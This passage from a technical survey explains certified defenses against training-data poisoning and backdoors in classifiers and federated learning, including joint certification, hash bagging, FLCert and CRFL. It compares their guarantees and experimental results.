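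The paper's more original idea is joint certification. Suppose rNN correctly labels one image "3" and another "8", in both cases five votes ahead of the label "5", and ties go to "5". The formula certifies each image against two poisoned examples, so with three, the pair's certified accuracy is 0. But an attacker with three examples can't make both images fail. At best, each of the three adds a vote for "5" to both images' neighborhoods. The attacker must still remove two votes for "3" from the first image and two for "8" from the second. Those four votes belong to four different training examples, and the attacker can change only three. Joint certification therefore gives the pair a certified accuracy of one half.

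The same reasoning applies to any group of images with different predicted labels. It doesn't work for kNN, where an added neighbor pushes out an old one, so a single poisoned example may remove a vote for the predicted label of several images. To make the certificate as strong as possible, Jia and colleagues first set aside the images that could be certified individually and those that couldn't be certified even in a group, then grouped the rest. A joint certificate gives the number of images in a group that survive an attack but doesn't identify them, so it can be used to state a system's accuracy but doesn't help someone who needs to trust one particular prediction.

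With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. Joint certification contributed 15.1 points, about two thirds of the lead over bagging. Jia and colleagues calculate that 1,000 modified examples can corrupt 2,000 of the 2,500 models in Deep Partition Aggregation, so its certified accuracy should be 0. That would put rNN at about 41% and bagging at about 18%, both low for a dataset that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly.

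The comparison also depends on Jia and colleagues' setup. They tuned the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack, which is why each bagging network trained on only 20 images. Nearest neighbors need a good measure of similarity, so they compared images using a classic hand-designed description of edges. They avoided pretrained features in the main comparison because an attacker might have poisoned the pretrained model. In a separate experiment, they assumed the pretrained model was not poisoned and used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. At 500 poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, this raised kNN's certified accuracy by 43.0 points, so good features mattered more than any difference between the voting methods.

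Certified accuracy was about the same against backdoors, which the team tested with a white square in the corner of each test image. The vote count protects the label that a classifier trained on clean data would give the image with the square. It doesn't stop an attacker from finding a pattern that fools that classifier.

### Known subsamples and hash bagging

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) extended joint certification to bagging in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. They use integer programming to search for the attack that changes the most predictions at once. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for large test sets with ten labels, so they split the test set into small groups and add up the worst case for each group. The resulting guarantee is valid but somewhat smaller.

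Chen and colleagues also objected to random subsampling. Jia and colleagues' bagging certificate concerns the vote over all possible subsamples, which the defender estimates by drawing new ones from the data after the attack. Chen and colleagues instead consider an attacker who knows which examples each model will receive. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, 50 models trained on 1,000 images each, so each of the 50,000 images was in one subsample on average. By chance, though, about two dozen images would be in six or more, and five well-chosen images from that group can be in the training subsamples of more than half of the models.

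Their remedy, hash bagging, assigns examples to models by hash function. One hash function divides the data into disjoint parts, and a defender who wants more models adds further hash functions, each with its own division. Any example then affects at most a known number of models. For the 50 CIFAR-10 models, certified accuracy at an attack of size five (counting a modification as two) was:

| Subsampling | Certificate | Certified accuracy |
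|---|---|---|
| Random | One image at a time | 0% |
| Random | Joint | 0% |
| Hash | One image at a time | 58.6% |
| Hash | Joint, in small groups | 61.5% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the subsampling and little from joint certification. But with these settings, hash bagging is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation, because one hash function is enough for all 50 models. Chen and colleagues found that robustness peaks at these settings and falls slightly once the subsamples overlap. Hash bagging thus lets the defender choose the number and size of subsamples more freely, but it doesn't certify more than the best disjoint partition does.

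Chen and colleagues were also skeptical of nearest neighbors, which work only where similar examples tend to have the same label and might not scale to large tasks.

Most later defenses built on splitting the training data into disjoint parts. Finite Aggregation (2022) splits the data more finely and recombines the pieces into overlapping training sets. Run-Off Election (2023) adds a second round in which the models vote between the two leading labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends Deep Partition Aggregation's vote-gap rule to data whose examples depend on one another, such as the nodes of a graph.

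### Assuming less than the worst

All of these voting methods count a model as compromised if its training data contains even one poisoned example. Two papers from 2026 examine how much a defender can gain by dropping that assumption.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit how much the attacker can change each poisoned example. Their framework adds noise to the examples that remain after subsampling. Without noise, it reproduces the bagging certificate exactly for modified examples. If the changes are small, noise can hide them, and the model may withstand the attack. On MNIST, this certified robustness against substantially more poisoned images than plain bagging when each could change by an ℓ2 size of 1, but the advantage had almost disappeared at a size of 2. Noise also lowers accuracy when there is no attack,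 so plain bagging remains the better choice against an attacker who can rewrite whole images.

The combination does much better than noise alone against backdoors. On the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea certified over 45% accuracy with 2% of the training images poisoned, when each of those images and the test image could change by up to 1 in ℓ2 norm and the labels stayed correct. An earlier method that adds noise to the full training set certified nothing when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned. Its noise must mask the changes in all 260 or so poisoned images at once, while a subsample of 100 contains only two of them on average. Poisoning 2% of the images is a far stronger attack than changing two values, as in the group's feasibility study, but 45% is again less than always answering "1" would get.

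Rose and Oprea also describe work by Aman Saxena and colleagues from May 2026, who add noise only to the test image and keep the training data in disjoint parts. The defender can then train the models once and reuse them for any number of backdoor certificates.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead use knowledge of the models. They consider attackers who change only labels, and compute how many labels in each part must change before that part's model switches its vote, which may be 20 rather than one. With 10 parts on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images were safe from 219 changed labels. With 1,000 parts, the number was 173. The gap was wider on MNIST, at 356 changed labels for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200.

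This reverses the usual advice, which is to divide the data finely so that each poisoned example affects less of the vote. A model trained on 5,000 examples can tolerate many wrong labels, but a single one may change the prediction of a model trained on 50. One model trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy at 1,000 changed labels, whereas a vote among models trained on 1,000 disjoint parts can never certify more than 500 without analyzing the individual models. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model that mathematicians can analyze directly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also apply the networks to features learned without labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can change the images.

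## Votes over clients: ensemble federated learning and FLCert

Bagging and related methods assume that the defender holds the training data. In federated learning, the data stay with the clients, such as phones or hospitals, and the server has no access to them. The server sends its current model to the clients, each client trains it further on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into the next global model. This repeats for hundreds of rounds.

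A certificate that counts poisoned examples is no use in federated learning. It may hold for 100 poisoned examples, but a malicious client can poison all of its data, however much that is, or skip training and send an arbitrary update. The standard method, FedAvg, averages the clients' updates, so an attacker who controls one client can move the model anywhere with a large enough update.

Several methods combine updates in ways meant to limit the influence of malicious clients. Median takes the middle value of each model parameter, Trimmed-mean drops the extreme values before averaging, and Krum keeps only the update closest to the others. In 2020 Minghong Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong designed attacks that still badly damaged models trained with these methods, which gave the group a reason to look for a proof of robustness.

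### One model per set of clients

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), Cao, Jia and Gong applied bagging to clients. The server draws many random sets of s clients, trains a separate global model with each set, and takes a vote over the models' predictions. They call this ensemble federated learning. A malicious client can ruin every model it helps to train but has no influence on the others.

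Suppose r of the n clients are malicious. The share of sets that contain none of them is

u = (n − r)/n · (n − r − 1)/(n − 1) · … · (n − r − s + 1)/(n − s + 1).

The worst case is the same as for bagging, with 1 − u as the share of votes that switch from the top label to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe as long as

p − q > 2(1 − u).

The certified security level is the largest r that satisfies this condition, and the prediction provably stays the same with up to that many malicious clients. For example, with 1,000 clients, sets of ten, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the level is 49. With 49 malicious clients, 60.4% of the sets are clean, so the top label keeps at least 0.504 and the runner-up gets at most 0.496. With 50, the order of these bounds reverses.

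The proof requires that the same set of clients always produces the same model, so the server fixes the random seed used in training. It makes no other assumption about the training method, and without one the bound is tight. (The published condition also rounds the probabilities to whole numbers of sets, which makes no difference here.)

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten clients from 1,000, so Cao, Jia and Gong trained 500 models and estimated the label probabilities from their votes. They used the Clopper-Pearson bound and divided the error tolerance α among the test inputs. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, each bound may fail with probability at most one in ten million. If all 500 models agree, the lower bound for the top label's probability is then 0.968, which certifies 60 malicious clients. In the MNIST experiment, certified accuracy fell to zero at 61. Training more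 models would hardly have helped, because the main constraint is the size of the sets. Even a vote known to be unanimous over all possible sets certifies only 66 malicious clients.

When data were spread evenly across the clients, Cao, Jia and Gong certified 88% accuracy on MNIST with 20 of the 1,000 clients malicious. Real clients tend to have different data, since one person's photographs don't look like another's. When the clients' data differed strongly, certified accuracy was still 83% with 10 malicious clients. Each model was less accurate, but voting recovered much of the lost accuracy. The second test used smartphone sensor data from 30 people to recognize activities such as walking and standing, and certified accuracy fell to zero with nine malicious clients.

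### Random sets or fixed groups

FLCert extends this work with a second way of grouping clients. FLCert-P (for "probabilistic") keeps the random sets and the condition above. FLCert-D (for "deterministic") divides clients into disjoint groups, as Deep Partition Aggregation divides training examples. The server assigns each client to one of N groups by hashing its user ID, and each group trains one model. Clients can't change their IDs after registering, so an attacker can't move a client to another group.

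Under FLCert-D, a malicious client can change at most one vote, so the vote-counting argument for nearest neighbors applies unchanged. The certified security level is half the gap between the top two labels' votes, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the gap is reduced by one vote before halving. This guarantee holds with certainty, unlike FLCert-P's.

In the MNIST experiments, Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 clients into 500 groups of about two. When the vote is unanimous, FLCert-P can certify a prediction against up to 270 malicious clients and FLCert-D against up to 250, compared with 60 for sets of ten clients. FLCert-P's maximum is higher because several malicious clients often land in the same random set, where they do no more damage than one. FLCert-D's guarantee must also cover the case where each is in a different group. FLCert-D certified more when there were few malicious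 clients, because its guarantee involves no estimation error. With 100 malicious clients, FLCert-D's certified accuracy was 81% when data were evenly spread and about 74% when they were uneven.

However, FLCert-P needs many models. By default, Cao and colleagues trained 20 models for CIFAR-10 and 15 for activity recognition, and FLCert-P certified nothing in either case. For CIFAR-10, even 20 unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.447 when the error tolerance is split across 10,000 images, so the procedure must always abstain. For a single image, the bound would be 0.708, enough to certify the prediction against four malicious clients out of 100.

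With 500 random pairs of people instead of 15, FLCert-P could certify some activity predictions against eight malicious clients out of 30, but each person would then help to train about 33 models. Training one model for each of the 435 possible pairs would take less computation and give exact label probabilities.

FLCert-D can certify robustness against at most half as many malicious clients as there are groups, however many clients take part. With 500 groups, the limit is 250 malicious clients, which is a quarter of the total when there are 1,000 clients. Cao and colleagues also tested next-word prediction with 500 groups on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, where 250 clients are only 0.3% of the total. They point out that an attacker can simulate many fake phones on one powerful computer. The guarantee is therefore more useful when the clients are hospitals, which are hard to fake, than when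 they are users of a free app.

### The cost of many models

Cao and colleagues argue that FLCert need not require extra communication or computation from clients. They trained a single global model for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so the average client took part in 100 rounds. FLCert can train each group for 100 rounds with all its members, so each client does the same amount of work. With this training, FLCert-D's certified accuracy at 100 malicious clients was 73%, only one point below what longer training achieved, because small groups have less data to fit and their models converge sooner.

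This holds if each client belongs to about one group. In the 2021 experiment on MNIST, which used 500 sets of ten clients, each client helped train five models on average.

The drawback is instead a loss of accuracy. With two clients per group, each MNIST model learns from about 120 images, and on all five datasets the vote was less accurate than a single global model when nobody attacked. Adding groups lets the vote tolerate more malicious clients but makes this loss larger.

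Prediction also takes more storage and computation, because all 500 models have to be stored and run on every input. Cao and colleagues consider this manageable, since the models can run in parallel and compression can shrink them. That is reasonable if the server makes the predictions. If phones make their own, as a keyboard app might, every phone has to download and run 500 models, and the claim that clients bear no extra burden no longer holds.

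In experiments with actual attacks, FLCert did better than a single model when many clients were malicious, but with few or none the single model was usually as good or better. FLTrust, Cao's earlier empirical defense, was robust in these tests even with a single model. It compares each client's update with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset, here 100 examples. FLCert's advantage over FLTrust is its proof of robustness. Using FLTrust within each FLCert group gave the highest certified accuracy when few clients were malicious.

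### CRFL and the argument over what counts as an attack

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, objected that ensemble federated learning requires training hundreds of models, and proposed a certificate for a single model. After each round, their server scales down the combined model's parameters if they exceed a size limit, then adds Gaussian noise to them. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among them.

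The proof compares a clean training run with an attacked one. Because of the noise, each run could end in a whole cloud of possible models. Xie and colleagues bound how far an attack can push the two clouds apart, and show that every later round of honest training with clipping and noise brings them closer together. The prediction is safe if the final distance between the clouds, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most

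−ln(1 − (√p − √q)²).

CRFL's attacker is much more limited than FLCert's. All malicious clients attack once, in the same round, and train honestly the rest of the time. The proof limits the size of the backdoor they add in that round, the share of their examples they add it to, and how much they scale up their updates. It also requires a convex loss function, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. This excludes ordinary neural networks. The experiments use logistic regression on handwritten characters and loan records.

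Cao and colleagues replied that a malicious client doesn't have to keep to these limits, so a single client using a different attack can defeat CRFL. Their plots therefore show CRFL's certified accuracy as zero with one or more malicious clients. They didn't demonstrate such an attack, but the argument is sound. CRFL's server limits the size of the combined model but not of each update, so a client that sends an enormous update in the last round determines the direction of the final model. With a size limit of 15, the default noise of 0.01 per parameter would do little to hide that direction.

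The objection about overhead was valid for the 2021 design but is weaker against FLCert, which can keep each client's work the same. CRFL also takes considerable computation at prediction time, since it uses 1,000 noisy copies of its model, twice as many as FLCert's 500 models.

Cao and colleagues called FLCert the first federated learning framework with provable security against poisoning attacks, and Xie and colleagues called CRFL the first certifiably robust one against backdoor attacks. Ensemble federated learning, which Xie and colleagues describe as concurrent work, already covered backdoors because its proof holds whatever malicious clients do. CRFL added a certificate for a single jointly trained model, using noise on the parameters.

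### Certificates from privacy

Chulin Xie's next certificate dropped the restrictions on what a malicious client may do. In many federated systems, the server already clips each client's update and adds noise to the sum, so that the final model reveals little about any one client. The clipping and noise also limit how much any client can change the model, and Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) base their certificate on this limit in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*.

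The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on two numbers, ε and δ, and smaller values mean more privacy. If the randomly trained model has an average confidence of A in the top label and B in the runner-up, the prediction survives any number of malicious clients below

K = (1/2ε) · ln[(A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

A smaller ε raises the maximum K but requires more noise, which narrows the gap between A and B. In a test with 200 clients and only the digits 0 and 1, the best setting was ε ≈ 0.63 with δ = 0.0029. At that setting, even a perfectly confident model (A = 1, B = 0) has K ≈ 4.5, so the certificate covers at most four malicious clients, or 2%. FLCert-D certified 81% accuracy on all ten digits with 10% of the clients malicious.

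The privacy certificate also requires training many models, because it applies to the average output over repeated training runs. Xie and colleagues estimated this average by training 1,000 models. By the standard accounting they use, each additional model weakens the privacy guarantee, so training all 1,000 multiplies ε by 1,000. The approach makes most sense for a system that adds the noise for privacy anyway and needs protection against only a few malicious clients.

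### FLCert's groups in later work

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) defends federated learning by voting over pieces of a test graph, as *GNNCert* does. The defense works for any backdoored model, but its guarantee concerns the trigger in the test graph, not the number of malicious clients.

Minghong Fang, the first author of the 2020 attack study, later worked with Wang and Gong on *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies FLCert-D's hashed groups to agents that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Each group of agents trains its own policy, and the policies vote on every action. When there is a fixed list of actions, the bound is the same as FLCert-D's.

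Some tasks call for a number instead, such as how hard to push, and a majority vote doesn't work for those. The ensemble then picks the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the policies' proposals. With N groups and r malicious agents, where r is less than N/2, an attack can move the chosen action by at most

2w(N − r)/(N − 2r),

where w is the largest distance between any proposal and the chosen action before the attack. For five groups and two malicious agents, this is 6w, so the guarantee is only useful if the policies nearly agree to begin with.

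By default, the experiments split 30 agents, nine of them malicious, into five groups. The theorem covers at most two malicious agents in that case, and nine would usually be spread across four or all five groups. The ensemble still did well. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a new attack by Fang and colleagues cut the reward of an existing defense from 500 to 101.4, and using the same defense inside each group brought it back to 500. The theorem doesn't cover this result, and much of the protection probably came from the defense inside the groups, because an ensemble that used plain averaging there remained vulnerable.

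Small groups also have trouble when each client has examples of only a few labels. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, gave 100 clients 50 MNIST images each, with only two digits per client. A random group of about five clients may lack several digits, and its model then can't recognize them. In CARVY-FL, the server compares the clients' first updates to infer which clients have similar data, and spreads those clients over different groups. It then applies FLCert-D's vote count. The largest numbers of malicious clients at which certified accuracy stayed above a given level were:

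| Certified accuracy above | FLCert-D | CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

Twenty groups can certify at most ten malicious clients, so nine is close to the limit. Accuracy without an attack was about 90% for both methods. Putting similar clients in the same group reduced accuracy to 26.7%, because no model learned to tell one group's digits from another's.

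Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate a client's first update to influence where the server places it. A more serious problem for the certificate is that CARVY-FL forms its groups from all the first updates together, so one extreme update could also move honest clients and change many groups at once. FLCert-D's proof assumes that a malicious client changes only one group, which hashing fixed user IDs ensures. CARVY-FL's group inference can fail even without an attacker. In one of ten runs on a dataset of clothing images, the server formed 25 groups instead of 20. The vote-count proof therefore covers only clients that turn malicious after the server has formed the groups.
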